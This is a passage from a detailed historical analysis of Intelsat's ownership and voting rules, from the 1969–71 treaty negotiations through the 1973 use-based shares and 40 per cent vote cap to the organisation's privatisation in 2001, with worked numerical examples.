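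The delegations also disagreed over whether domestic traffic should count toward each country's share. Without it, the forecast American share was 31.6 per cent, just below the third needed to block a two-thirds majority. The United States, Britain, Japan and Malaysia wanted to count all use of the jointly owned satellites, while Canada, Italy, Switzerland and India wanted to count only international traffic. Canada's delegate admitted that large countries like Canada were the most likely to use satellites domestically, so the delegate was arguing for a smaller Canadian share. However, Canada was planning its own domestic satellite and might not have sent much of that traffic through Intelsat anyway.

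The same delegate recalled that counting domestic traffic in 1964 would have given the United States and Canada about 99 per cent of the investment. This seems to conflict with Forethought's account that the 1964 estimates included long domestic calls. Perhaps the negotiators counted calls to places like Hawaii but left out calls within mainland North America.

Most delegations had lost faith in forecasts by this point. The 1964 quotas rested on estimates of traffic in 1968, and an American comparison for nine members found that actual use ranged from 210 per cent above the estimate to 70 per cent below it. Britain spoke of "fairly bitter experience" and wanted to count only past use, but the Dutch also wanted to include future use that members guaranteed, because satellites are long-term investments. The Americans replied that members would make low forecasts if they had to pay for the use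 they forecast, and Intelsat would then build too little capacity.

Countries also disagreed about how often to recalculate investment shares. Annual changes would keep investment close to use, but could change who qualified for a seat on the governing body. Thirteen members of the Interim Committee had favoured annual changes. Australia, New Zealand, Iran and Nigeria preferred three years, partly because governments needed time to approve the money. Germany suggested annual changes only for members whose share of traffic had changed by at least one per cent.

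Australia objected to any automatic formula. Its delegate thought it unacceptable that a country might have to invest more because of "the accident of traffic incidence" elsewhere. Australia wanted the members to set new quotas by considering existing shares, past and expected use, each member's wishes and the size of the governing body. That would have been more flexible, but it would have required a new negotiation every few years.

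### The Japanese-Australian compromise

Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, had hoped to finish in one session, but the talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn led the delegation from the end of 1969 and later chaired the conference. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), he said the breakthrough came in May 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of solutions. The conference adopted the package, and a "mini-package" settled the remaining issues in May 1971. Washburn didn't say which terms belonged to which package, so what follows describes the settlement as a whole.

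Japan and Australia were well placed to broker a deal because both had already suggested that an international secretariat do some of the administration while one company, presumably Comsat, did the technical work. They drafted the terms on which Comsat gave up its majority, even though Washington, according to Forethought, had brought them into the 1964 talks as a counterweight to Europe.

The United States accepted that no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the Board of Governors, however much it owned. Comsat would keep technical management under contract for six more years, after which an international executive would take over. The handover went further than Doyle and Miller had thought acceptable in late 1968, when they wrote that the United States could not risk letting international civil servants run the satellites. The Americans did get a promise that the executive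 would contract out as much of the work as practicable.

In return, the other members gave up their demand for a quicker change of manager. The developing countries didn't get Kuwait's 40 per cent, but they could share seats on the Board of Governors and had equal votes in two other bodies. Washburn thought they felt reasonably well represented.

Europe won the right to build regional systems, but their sponsors had to submit them for review. The Assembly of Parties would give its opinion on whether they were technically compatible with Intelsat and whether they would do it significant economic harm. After a long argument about penalties, the delegates agreed that these findings would only be recommendations. Europe still needed American rockets. In a letter that the State Department has since published, an American official discussed preliminary assurances to European governments about what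 Washington would do if the Assembly found against a European system. The official considered the wording of the relevant article ambiguous and wanted to clarify it without harming either Intelsat or European cooperation on the American space programme after Apollo.

Washburn recalled that Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the settlement as a personal defeat, while his colleague Johnson fought hard on each point and then moved on.

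### Did the United States trade later influence for early speed?

The evidence supports a limited version of this claim, that the United States agreed in 1964 to reopen the terms later largely to get a quick agreement. When Seavey asked Carter why Washington had been willing to do this, Carter said the simple answer, though only a partial one, was the urgency of reaching agreement. The American paper of February 1964 makes this more credible. A government that expects its bargaining power to decline would normally want permanent terms at once, so the Americans must have valued speed highly or doubted that they could get permanent terms at all.

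There is much less evidence that American officials intended to give up control. Their 1967 proposals would have kept a veto, a single global system and Comsat as manager. The briefing papers of 1968 treated the veto as something to trade for new concessions. If officials had already agreed in 1964 to lose the veto in return for a quick start, they would have had no reason to expect further concessions for giving it up. However, the United States itself proposed tying investment to use, which would reduce its share from more than half to perhaps a third.

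The most direct statements about motives come from interviews in 1985, and hindsight may have affected them. By then Intelsat was a success with 110 members. Colino was its Director General, Carter worked there, and Seavey interviewed both at its headquarters. They may naturally have remembered the outcome as something sensible people had foreseen. Washburn said Comsat knew that its percentage would fall because use would grow faster in other countries, but he was describing the talks of 1969 to 1971, so it doesn't follow that anyone at Comsat had accepted this in 1964.

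It is also hard to tell how much time the concession saved. The interim agreements took about six months from the Rome meeting to signature, compared with 27 months for the permanent ones, and leaving the hardest questions for later must have helped. But only 19 countries settled the 1964 texts, while the later conference began with 67 members. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, four months before anyone signed.

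## 1973: votes recalculated every year from use

The permanent agreements replaced Intelsat's fixed quotas with shares that followed traffic, but they nearly missed the deadline for taking effect. The main Agreement needed ratification by two-thirds of the states in the interim arrangements, and the ratifying states had to account for two-thirds of the quotas, so it could not start without the United States. It had to take effect within eighteen months of 20 August 1971. *"Intelsat" Agreement and Operating Agreement* (1971), a notice in *International Legal Materials*, lists 57 governments that had signed by 17 September 1971, though most still had to ratify. The United Nations Treaty Series records at least five ratifications between 12 and 14 December 1972. The last of these probably completed the two-thirds, because the agreements came into force exactly sixty days later, on 12 February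 1973, eight days before the deadline. If the members had missed it, the interim arrangements and Comsat's majority would have continued.

### How Intelsat measured use

Article 6 of Intelsat's Operating Agreement set out how to measure the use on which each investment share depended. Intelsat took the charges that the Signatory owed for the previous six months and divided them by the number of days for which it owed them. The share was then

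*s* = 100 × *u* ÷ *U*

where *u* is the Signatory's average daily charge and *U* is the sum of these daily figures for all Signatories.

The daily average favoured newcomers. Suppose one telephone company owes 1.8 million dollars for 180 days of service, and another, whose ground station opened 100 days before the calculation, owes 1 million. Both average 10,000 dollars a day, so they get equal shares, although the second owes much less in total. The method would also have counted a brief burst of traffic, such as a month of televised sport, as if it had lasted all year. Intelsat therefore ignored the charges of any Signatory that had owed them for fewer than ninety days.

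Intelsat recalculated the shares on 1 March each year. It also recalculated them when a Signatory joined or left, and a country that had just begun to use its own ground station could ask for a recalculation after ninety days. The agreement allowed no annual recalculation in its first six months, so the first one took place on 1 March 1974.

These rules settled two of the arguments from the conference. Votes depended only on past use, as Britain had wanted, and were reset every year, although Australia and several others had asked for every three years. Traffic between March and August hardly affected votes, because the annual calculation used only the six months before 1 March.

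The minimum share was 0.05 per cent. The Operating Agreement capped the total of the members' net capital contributions and outstanding contracts at 500 million dollars, so the smallest share committed its holder to at most 250,000 dollars unless the members raised the cap.

### Declining a larger share

Australia had complained that under an automatic formula a country might have to invest more because of changes in traffic elsewhere. Article 6 partly addressed this objection by letting a Signatory whose share was about to rise ask for a smaller increase or none. The request succeeded only to the extent that other Signatories volunteered to take larger shares.

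Suppose a Signatory's share is due to rise from 2 to 5 per cent, and it asks to stay at 2. Two others, with 20 and 10 per cent, offer to take as much as they can get. Intelsat divides the three percentage points between them in proportion to their existing shares, so the larger receives two points and the smaller receives one. If the two together want only 1.5 points, the first Signatory ends up with 3.5 per cent. The adjustment lasts until the next 1 March.

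Votes moved with the shares, so a Signatory with money to spare could gain influence this way, but only by buying shares that others had declined.

The Signatories loosened these rules at a meeting in Singapore in April 1995. *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (República de Colombia, 2002), a Colombian decree, prints the treaties with the new wording. Any Signatory could ask for a smaller share than it held, but none could hold more than 150 per cent of its percentage of use. A company with 10 per cent of the traffic could therefore own up to 15 per cent of Intelsat. A year later the Signatories approved a change that would let them alter the 0.05 per cent minimum, according to the Cypriot law that ratified the Operating Agreement, *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (Επίσημη Εφημερίδα της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας, 1998).

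### What members paid in and got back

Under the 1964 agreements, a member could decline to contribute beyond the original estimate. From 1973, a Signatory that was three months late in paying its capital contribution automatically lost its rights, including its votes. After another three months, the Board of Governors could recommend its expulsion.

The Board set the rate of return that signatories earned on their capital. Article 8 required it to allow for the risk of the investment and then stay as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets. Signatories would have had a financial reason to seek large shares if the rate were much higher, or to avoid them if it were much lower. Even at a market rate, a telephone company could lose money if banks in its own country charged more for loans, which is probably one reason the members wanted a way to decline larger shares.

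This return was not guaranteed, because Intelsat paid it last, after running costs, working funds, capital repayments and anything it owed to former members.

When shares changed, the Signatories that gained paid those that lost, based on the book value of Intelsat's property (its cost, less depreciation and debts). Article 7 adjusted this value by adding any shortfall if Intelsat had paid Signatories less than the agreed return, and subtracting any excess if it had paid more. Each Signatory paid or received the adjusted value multiplied by the change in its share.

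Intelsat aimed to earn only about the market return, and property that earns the market return is worth roughly what its owners have put into it. This made it much easier for the early investors, who had taken the greatest risks, to accept a transfer price taken from the accounts. If satellites had been earning huge profits, Comsat would have had to sell part of a valuable business at cost every time its share fell.

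A larger share no longer helped a country's manufacturers win contracts. Under the 1964 agreements, Intelsat was to spread contracts roughly in proportion to quotas when tenders were comparable. The 1971 text replaced this with a rule that the award in such cases should encourage worldwide competition.

### Who got a seat

Article IX of the main Agreement offered three ways onto the Board of Governors:

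- A Signatory could have its own Governor if its investment share reached a minimum.
- Two or more smaller Signatories could share a Governor if their combined shares reached that minimum.
- Five or more Signatories from one region could share a Governor however small their shares were.

The minimum share was at first that of the thirteenth-largest Signatory. After that, the Meeting of Signatories set it every year, aiming for about twenty Governors besides those from the regional groups. If there were more than twenty-two, the minimum moved up to the share of the next-larger Signatory, and if there were fewer than twenty, it moved down. There could be at most five regional groups, and no more than two from any one of the regions the ITU defined in 1965.

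The regional seats were a considerable gain for poor countries. Five members with the smallest possible share, 0.25 per cent in total, could now get a seat together. The 1964 rule required 1.5 per cent, which would have taken thirty such members.

### Which traffic gave votes

The delegations had argued over whether domestic traffic should count towards shares, and the final text was a compromise. All use of Intelsat's own satellites counted towards the capital a Signatory had to supply, but a Governor's votes came only from the part of the share due to certain traffic. This included international services open to the public and domestic services that crossed the high seas or another country's territory, so the United States got votes for calls to Hawaii and Alaska.

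Domestic services across exceptional natural barriers could also count, if no high-capacity land link existed and the Meeting of Signatories had approved them beforehand. Calls between ordinary mainland cities did not count, nor did specialised services such as navigation or weather observation. A country that used Intelsat mainly for its domestic network could therefore own 5 per cent of the organisation but have far fewer than 5 per cent of the votes.

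Article IX then limited the largest member. No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of all the votes represented on the Board. The treaty spread any excess equally among the other Governors, instead of dividing it according to their shares. If *T* is the total voting weight on a Board with *n* Governors, and the largest Governor's weight *v* is more than 0.4*T*, each of the others gains

(*v* − 0.4*T*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

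The total *T* left out Signatories without a seat and traffic that gave no votes, so the cap could affect a member with slightly less than 40 per cent of the investment. If the Governors' weights added up to 90 points, for instance, the limit was 36 points.

### Two ways to pass a decision

The Board had to try for unanimity. If it failed, it could still take a decision of substance in either of these ways:

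- At least four Governors voted in favour, with at least two-thirds of the total voting weight among them.
- All the Governors except three voted in favour, whatever their combined weight.

Both thresholds referred to the whole Board and not just to those present, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

To block a decision, opponents normally needed more than a third of the weight and at least four Governors. More than a third of the weight kept supporters below two-thirds, but three opponents with that much weight could still lose if everybody else voted in favour. There was one unlikely exception, in which a motion failed because only three Governors supported it, even if they had two-thirds of the weight.

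The European governments thus got the rule they had asked for in 1968, under which the three largest investors, even voting together, could neither block nor pass a decision.

The quorum rules were similar. A meeting could go ahead with a majority of the Governors holding two-thirds of the voting weight, or with all but three Governors regardless of weight. Comsat had been able to prevent a meeting of the Interim Committee by staying away, but now no Governor could do so unless at least three others also stayed away.

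Each Governor had one vote on procedural questions, and a simple majority of those voting decided them. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural. Two-thirds of the Governors voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman, so a large member could not use its voting weight to have a question reclassified.

### A worked example

Suppose that a Board has 25 Governors and that member A accounts for half of all use (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that every Signatory is represented and that all traffic counts toward votes.

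| Governor | Share of use and capital, each (%) | Votes after the cap, each (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 50.00 | 40.00 |
| B | 10.00 | 10.42 |
| C | 6.00 | 6.42 |
| D | 5.00 | 5.42 |
| E | 4.50 | 4.92 |
| 15 medium-sized members or groups | 1.55 | 1.97 |
| 5 regional groups | 0.25 | 0.67 |

If the Board calls for 100 million dollars of capital, A pays 50 million but can cast only 40 per cent of the votes. The other ten percentage points are split equally among the remaining 24 Governors, who get 0.42 points each. This adds about 4 per cent to B's votes and more than doubles those of a regional group.

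A needs another 26.67 points to reach the two-thirds required to pass a proposal. B, C, D and E together have 27.17, so A can win if all four support it. If B refuses, A needs C, D, E and at least six smaller Governors. Without the cap, support from B, C and one medium-sized Governor would have been enough.

To block a proposal, A needs the support of only three other Governors, of any size, because it already has more than a third of the weight. Three regional groups would be enough, even if their members together owned just 0.75 per cent of Intelsat. If A can find only two allies, the other 22 Governors can overrule it.

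B, C, D and E together have too few votes to block A's proposals. They need four more Governors, at least three of them medium-sized.

A member in this position can no longer pass ordinary motions alone, as Comsat could in 1964. It has kept most of its veto, because it could nearly always find three allies among 24 Governors. The 40 per cent cap did little to change this, since 40 per cent is still more than a third of the votes. The negotiators would have needed a lower cap, such as the 25 per cent that Inmarsat's founders later chose, to make a large member depend on allies with substantial votes of their own.

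### What happens when a share falls

Suppose other countries' traffic grows quickly and A's percentage of use drops from 50 to 40. Intelsat's property originally cost 700 million dollars. Depreciation comes to 250 million and debts to 50 million, and the members have received the agreed return in full. The valuation is therefore 400 million.

A gives up ten percentage points and receives 40 million dollars. If B's share has risen from 10 to 14 per cent, B pays 16 million of that, and the other Signatories whose shares have grown pay the remaining 24 million. From then on, A owes 40 per cent of any new capital instead of 50 per cent.

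A still has 40 per cent of the votes, which is what the cap had limited it to before. A regional group whose investment share has stayed at 0.25 per cent drops from 0.67 to 0.25 per cent of the votes, because there is no longer any excess to divide. The smallest members therefore had an interest in the largest one's investment share staying above the cap.

New investment shares took effect for financial purposes on 1 March, but the Board kept the old voting weights until the next annual Meeting of Signatories.

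A further fall in A's share of traffic would weaken its veto more, and the cap would not be the cause. At 30 per cent, A and three regional groups would have 30.75 points, which is less than a third, so A would need at least one more substantial ally to block anything. The American share eventually fell below 30 per cent.

Domestic traffic could have the same effect sooner. Suppose A has 40 per cent of use, but 12 of those points come from calls between its mainland cities. A still supplies 40 per cent of the capital, but the 12 points are excluded when votes are calculated. That leaves it with 28 points out of 88, or 31.8 per cent of the vote, and three regional groups would not bring it up to a third.

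### What the Board could not decide

Governments also met in one body and Signatories in another, and each member had one vote. In both, substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the members present and voting.

| Body | Votes | Ordinary meetings | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One per state | Every two years | Amendments to the main Agreement; specialised services; findings on separate satellite systems; confirming the Director General |
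| Meeting of Signatories | One per Signatory | Every year | General rules on ground stations, capacity and charges; raising the capital ceiling; amendments to the Operating Agreement; expelling a Signatory |
| Board of Governors | By use, up to 40 per cent | At least four times a year | Satellites, contracts, budgets, charges, capital calls and loans; appointing the Director General |

The Agreement called the Assembly of Parties the principal organ of Intelsat, but this was largely a matter of prestige, as the State Department had advised in 1968. On general policy, the Assembly could only offer views and recommendations. The Board had to consider these properly and report what it had done about them and why. Article VI barred each body from overriding or delaying another's decisions, so the Assembly could not cancel a contract or cut a charge, even by a unanimous vote.

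The Meeting of Signatories had more practical power. It set the general rules for charges that the Board had to follow, but it could do so only on the Board's recommendation. It also controlled how large Intelsat could grow, because the Board could raise the capital ceiling by only a tenth, from 500 to 550 million dollars, without the Meeting's approval.

If 80 Signatories voted on a higher ceiling, 27 could defeat it, and those 27 might together hold only 1.35 per cent of the investment. Small members could therefore stop large ones from committing everyone to a much bigger system, even if the small members had little say over how the Board spent the money it had.

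### Amending the treaties and leaving

Any amendment to the main Agreement needed a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. To take effect, it then had to be ratified either by two-thirds of the Parties, provided they or their Signatories held two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 per cent of the Parties, whatever their shares. The Operating Agreement had equivalent rules for Signatories. An amendment bound all members, including those that had opposed it.

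The 40 per cent cap did not apply here, because the test used investment shares, not votes on the Board. In an Intelsat with 100 Parties, member A with half of the investment could block an amendment that two-thirds of the Parties had ratified. To keep the number of ratifying Parties below 85, it would need 15 other states to hold out too. A state could hold out simply by failing to ratify in time, since an amendment originally lapsed after eighteen months. The Assembly voted in Copenhagen in August 1995 to remove that time limit from the main Agreement.

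A member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, but normally still owed its percentage of contracts that the Board had already authorised. Intelsat then owed the member its percentage of the valuation used for transfers. With a share of 40 per cent and a valuation of 400 million dollars, A would be entitled to 160 million, less what it owed. Intelsat could pay this over the same period in which it repaid the other members' capital, so even its largest owner could not demand all of its money at once.

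## 1973 to 2001: the American share falls and Intelsat is sold

The American share of Intelsat fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to 19 per cent by 1996. Comsat was still the largest owner, but since 1973 it had needed allies to pass or block any substantive decision.

The table's count of 109 members in 1983 comes from Shifflet (1985), *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat*. The shares for 1983 and 1992 come from a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report lists only OECD members, so after 1964 the third column leaves out countries such as Brazil and India. The share for the end of 1994 comes from COMSAT's *Form 10-K/A* (1995), a filing for investors, and the 1996 figures come from GAO. The 1969 figure is the lowest the interim agreements allowed.

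| Date | American share (%) | Largest other holders (%) | Members |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| August 1964 | 61.0 | Britain 8.4, France 6.1, Germany 6.1 | 11 |
| February 1969 | at least 50.63 | | 67 |
| 1983 | 24.36 | Britain 12.99, France 5.45, Australia 3.45 | 109 |
| 1992 | 21.86 | Britain 12.05, Japan 4.50, France 4.24 | 124 |
| End of 1994 | 20.1 | | |
| July 1996 | 19 | | 139 |
| Probably late 1990s | about 20 | | |

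### Below 40 per cent, then below a third

The American share fell below both thresholds between February 1973 and 1983, probably in the 1970s. Until 1973, the limit on newcomers' quotas kept it above half. Shifflet dates the loss of Comsat's majority to the start of the permanent agreements, when shares began to follow use. Forecasts that Kuwait submitted to the conference had put the American share of international traffic in 1970 at 31.6 per cent. Calls to places like Hawaii also earned votes, so the share that counted for voting was probably higher. Even so, the 40 per cent cap, which the delegates had negotiated hard over, may have limited American votes for only a few years.

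The fall in the American investment share below 40 per cent made little difference to the United States, because the cap had already held its votes at that level. The other Governors lost only the few extra votes that the cap had given them.

The second threshold mattered more, because three small allies were no longer enough for a veto. In 1983 the United States was 9 points short of a third, and Britain could supply those alone, though the rules still required two more Governors to join them. In 1992 the gap was about 11.5 points. Britain could still cover it, as could Japan, France and Germany together. By 1996 the gap had grown to more than 14 points, and neither Britain alone nor the other three would have been enough if their shares had stayed at the 1992 level. (These sums treat investment shares as votes, which ignores domestic traffic and Signatories without a seat.)

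### Why the share fell

New members account for only a small part of the fall. Under the 1964 limit, newcomers could take at most 10.4 points from the American quota, but the share fell by 36.6 points between 1964 and 1983. Later newcomers probably mattered even less, because a country with hardly any traffic held only the minimum share. If all thirty countries that joined between 1983 and 1996 had held the minimum of 0.05 per cent each, they would have reduced the American share by less than 0.4 points, but it fell by more than five.

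The larger cause was the growth of other countries' traffic, which lowered Comsat's percentage even as its own business grew almost fifty-fold. According to COMSAT (1973), the company leased 66 voice half-circuits, each one end of a telephone link, at the end of 1965 and 3,146 by the spring of 1973. Only five countries had access to Early Bird when it began service, but about 120 countries and territories were using Intelsat full-time by the start of 1978, as COMSAT noted on its fifteenth anniversary.

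Some of the new use was domestic. COMSAT reported that the Board of Governors had approved in principle a five-year lease of six transponders (a satellite's radio repeaters) to Mexico for domestic telecommunications, with service due to begin in 1981. A lease like this raised the Mexican Signatory's investment share and lowered the other Signatories' shares, although most domestic traffic did not count toward a Signatory's votes.

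The American share fell by 2.50 points between 1983 and 1992, and the OECD's figures show roughly where it went. The individual entries add up to a gain of 0.87 points for the other OECD members and 1.63 points for countries outside the OECD. The OECD's printed 1983 total for its members is slightly higher than the sum of their entries, and using it would put nearly the whole gain outside the OECD. Either way, most of the American loss went to poorer or less industrialised Intelsat members, as would be expected under a formula based on use when telephone networks spread.

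Undersea cables probably contributed as well. In 1978 satellites carried about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications. From the mid-1980s, optical fibre greatly increased the capacity of cables. GAO reported that Intelsat's share of international telephone service fell significantly wherever fibre cables were available. The OECD explained that fibre was cheaper for connecting two points and had less delay. Telephone companies also owned the cables, usually without the government involvement that came with Intelsat.

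Cables lower a country's investment share only if it moves traffic off the satellites faster than other countries do. Suppose the United States has 24 of 100 units of use and moves 30 per cent of its traffic to cables, while everyone else moves 10 per cent. It then has 16.8 of the remaining 85.2 units, and its share falls to 19.7 per cent. Something like this may well have happened, because American carriers had some of the busiest routes, where cables made the most sense. But the OECD's figures aren't enough to isolate the effect. Britain, France and Canada also lost share between 1983 and 1992, while Japan and Germany, which had good access to cables too, gained.

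Voluntary share trades don't seem to explain much of the decline. Comsat told its investors that its ownership depended primarily on its use of the satellites. Later trades may even have raised Comsat's share. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reported a rise of about two points, "based on usage and investment". The item is undated, but it implies a share of about 18 per cent the year before, which best fits the period after GAO's 1996 report. By then a Signatory could own up to one and a half times its percentage of use, so Comsat may have bought part of the increase.

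Comsat received $19.8 million in 1992, $16.4 million in 1993 and $13.5 million in 1994 for the shares it gave up. Its share fell by about 1.8 percentage points between 1992 and the end of 1994, so the 1993 and 1994 payments come to roughly $17 million a point. That would value the whole of Intelsat at about $1.7 billion.

These shares had been quite a good investment. According to the OECD, Intelsat's cumulative rate of return from 1973 to 1991 was 15.9 per cent, against a target of 14. If that return was higher than Comsat's cost of capital, Comsat lost money as well as votes through the automatic sales at book value.

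### How often did the United States lose a vote?

The surviving accounts suggest that the Board decided mostly by consensus, and it is hard to find a decision that the United States lost on a vote. At its first meeting, in March 1973, the Board approved a $72 million contract with Hughes for three satellites. At its tenth meeting, it told the Secretary General to sign the management services contract (COMSAT, 1974). At its sixteenth, it authorised a request for proposals for the next generation of satellites, Intelsat V (COMSAT, 1975). These notices list the results but not how the Governors voted.

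In 1996 Comsat told GAO that Intelsat and Inmarsat typically worked by consensus among countries with different interests. Comsat had inside knowledge of the Board, but it also had a business reason to present Intelsat as well run. Votes could still matter under consensus, because Governors could work out in advance who was able to block a proposal and change the proposal accordingly. Some Signatories thought Intelsat made decisions too slowly to keep up with new technology and changing markets.

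The clearest setback for an American company involved Orion, which wanted to run its own international satellites. Article XIV of the treaty required a consultation on separate systems like this. According to the OECD, Orion's was the only one that the Assembly of Parties had found, by about 1993, could harm Intelsat economically. The finding didn't oblige the United States to stop Orion. A larger investment share would not have helped the Americans prevent the finding, because each state had one vote in the Assembly.

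### Rivals that needed no vote on the Board

The consultation procedure caused delay more often than it produced an adverse finding. Private companies also had to give details of their plans to Intelsat, the organisation they hoped to compete with. Intelsat Signatories' systems seem to have gone through the procedure more easily than outsiders' systems.

European telephone companies made extensive use of the freedom their governments had won in 1971. After the European Space Agency called in 1977 for an organisation to manage its communications satellites, 17 European operators formed Eutelsat. They copied Intelsat's two agreements and tied capital contributions to use of the system. The Arab countries also had a regional system, Arabsat, which Forethought lists among Intelsat's competitors in the 1980s.

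For several European companies, Eutelsat offered a much larger share than Intelsat did.

| Country | Share of Intelsat, 1992 (%) | Share of Eutelsat, 1991 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| France | 4.24 | 18.81 |
| Britain | 12.05 | 18.49 |
| Spain | 2.44 | 18.47 |
| Germany | 4.19 | 15.05 |

These companies had therefore invested in both Intelsat and a competitor. They also owned cables, so choosing how to send a call often meant choosing between two of their own investments. The OECD warned that such conflicts of interest would increasingly affect the organisations' commercial decisions.

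The United States opened its domestic satellite market to competition in 1972. According to GAO's *FCC Needs to Monitor a Changing International Telecommunications Market*, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to lower barriers to international competition in 1979. In 1984, the United States authorised private companies to build satellite systems that would compete directly with Intelsat and Inmarsat, which didn't require a vote at Intelsat. By 1996 one of these companies, PanAmSat, had four satellites and nearly global coverage.

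*INTELSAT*, written when the organisation had 110 members, rejected the charge that Intelsat was large and bureaucratic. It pointed out that fewer than 600 staff ran the global system and that operating costs took only 30 per cent of revenue.

The private systems were still small in 1990. The OECD measured satellite capacity in standard transponders, leaving out China and the former Soviet republics. Private international systems had 36 transponders, or 1.6 per cent of the total, while Intelsat had 776, or about a third. Intelsat's capacity was also growing, and the OECD expected it to reach 1,010 by 1995. The American decision of 1984 had allowed competition, but cables were still a much bigger commercial threat.

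The members then relaxed the rules. In 1992 the Assembly of Parties dropped the economic-harm test for systems that didn't connect to the public telephone network, and for those that did but carried no more than 1,250 standard circuits per satellite. The American government planned to remove all its restrictions on connections to that network by 1997. Officials told GAO that by 1996 the members were phasing out the economic tests altogether, though Intelsat still checked for radio interference.

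GAO noted that many Signatories also licensed satellite systems at home. A part-owner of Intelsat could therefore keep PanAmSat out of its country even if PanAmSat was cheaper, and American votes on Intelsat's Board could not prevent this. The companies that the United States had licensed depended on foreign regulators who often earned money from Intelsat, and the American government became increasingly interested in changing Intelsat itself.

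### Why the members agreed to a sale

Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same service, and this became expensive once it had competitors. Suppose a circuit costs 100 dollars to provide on a busy route and 300 on a quiet one, and there are three busy circuits for each quiet one. A uniform price of 150 dollars covers the costs. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 110. If Intelsat matches this price everywhere, it makes 10 dollars on each busy circuit and loses 190 on each quiet one. If it keeps the price at 150, it loses the customers on the busy route, whose payments covered the losses on the quiet one.

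Forethought argues that this is largely why rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat. Competition forced prices down in their markets, and because Intelsat charged a uniform rate, prices also fell for developing countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. The owners bore the loss in proportion to their shares, and OECD countries held about 65 per cent. During the Cold War the American government had a political reason to accept this loss, because cheap satellite links helped it to win friends in poor countries. That reason became much weaker when the Cold War ended.

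American officials also expected private companies to provide plenty of capacity. In 1997 testimony, Gleason, an acting associate administrator at the government's telecommunications agency, predicted about 1,000 new satellites over ten years, three-quarters of them commercial. Gleason also expected companies to spend about 50 billion dollars on new systems by the end of the century. Intelsat had 24 satellites at the time of GAO's survey, so by these figures it would soon be a small part of the industry.

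By 1996 the American government and Comsat had a joint plan to shrink Intelsat to about half its size and transfer the rest to a new company, in which the existing Signatories would own no more than 20 per cent. A group of American satellite firms wanted two new companies instead of one. *Telecommunications*, the summary of a longer GAO study, reported that abolishing Intelsat had too little support to be realistic.

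Developing countries resisted most, and many doubted that private companies would serve them at a reasonable price. An American Treasury official replied that no private company had ever refused service to any country. This offered some reassurance about access but did not address prices, and it described a time when countries could still turn to Intelsat instead.

These countries had little weight on the Board, but any change to the main treaty needed two-thirds of the states voting in the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote. Having one vote per state mattered most when the members were deciding whether to end weighted voting, and it probably helps to explain why the final arrangement kept an intergovernmental body with promises to protect poorer users.

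In March 2000 the US Congress enacted the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act), which set conditions for Intelsat's privatisation. These included an end to its treaty privileges and a sale of shares to the public to reduce the former Signatories' ownership. If Intelsat didn't meet the conditions, the FCC could restrict its services in the American market. The United States had one vote in the Assembly and about a fifth of the voting weight on the Board, but it could also put pressure on Intelsat by threatening its access to its largest market.

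The Act probably affected the timing and terms of the sale more than the decision to sell. An Intelsat committee was already reviewing restructuring proposals in 1996, and some Signatories wanted a more flexible organisation for their own commercial reasons. By early 2001 the Board had 27 Governors and a new chairman, Robin Turner of the British company Cable and Wireless. Intelsat quoted him as saying that privatisation would provide "the commercial tools" to compete.

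On 18 July 2001 the Signatories' investment shares became shares in the new company. A telephone company no longer had to buy a larger stake if it sent more calls by satellite, and it could remain an owner if it moved its traffic to cables. It could also try to sell its shares for more than their book value. This made the shares much more like Comsat's in 1964 than like Intelsat's since 1973.

American influence continued through regulation. In its *Order and Authorization* (2002), the FCC approved a transfer of licences to Intelsat from Comsat and Lockheed Martin, the defence company that had bought Comsat, after considering Intelsat's foreign ownership, national security and law enforcement.

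### Did the formula work, or did the Americans leave?

The more favourable reading of this history is that the United States, though dominant, accepted a rule that reduced its influence year after year and still stayed invested in Intelsat for 28 years after the permanent agreements took effect. The other reading is that it cooperated while it was in control, then helped to dismantle Intelsat once other countries had more say.

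The timing gives the second reading some support. By the time Washington authorised private competitors in 1984, its investment share had fallen below a quarter. But the move towards competition began earlier and was largely domestic. The United States opened its home satellite market in 1972, before it lost its majority at Intelsat, and it was breaking up AT&T's telephone monopoly at about the time it authorised the private satellites. A government that was opening its own largest telephone company to competition could have done the same to Intelsat without a grievance about voting rights.

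Comsat was looking for other revenue well before it lost majority ownership of Intelsat and the job of managing it. It first asked the FCC for permission to serve the domestic market in August 1966, when it still held more than half of Intelsat. By 1978 it had satellites for ships and domestic telephone calls, as well as a partnership with IBM and an insurance company. Shifflet proposed that the two losses pushed Comsat into other businesses, and they may at least have made it more eager.

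Dilution could also have weakened American support for Intelsat even if nobody resented the smaller share. With a quota of 61 per cent, Comsat would have borne 61 cents of every dollar that Intelsat's owners lost to a new competitor. By 1983 it would have borne 24 cents. The benefits of competition, such as lower prices for American callers and business for American satellite companies, did not shrink in the same way. As other countries took over more of Intelsat, the United States therefore had less to lose by exposing it to competition. This is an inference from the shares, and checking whether officials thought in these terms would require documents from the 1984 decision.

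The United States was not the only member to turn to alternatives. The Europeans built Eutelsat, and telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere invested in cables. Comsat probably increased its share of Intelsat in the late 1990s, which would be odd for an owner that wanted to leave because it had lost control. The evidence fits the first reading better for the 1970s, when the American share fell quickly and the United States did little to resist. From 1984 the United States acted increasingly outside Intelsat, but fibre and the uniform price would have caused Intelsat serious trouble even if the United States had kept all its votes.

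### What remained after the sale

The treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to check that the company kept the public commitments it had accepted in their 2001 Public Services Agreement. ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018) lists these as global coverage, global connectivity, access without discrimination, and protection for users who depend on the satellites as a lifeline.

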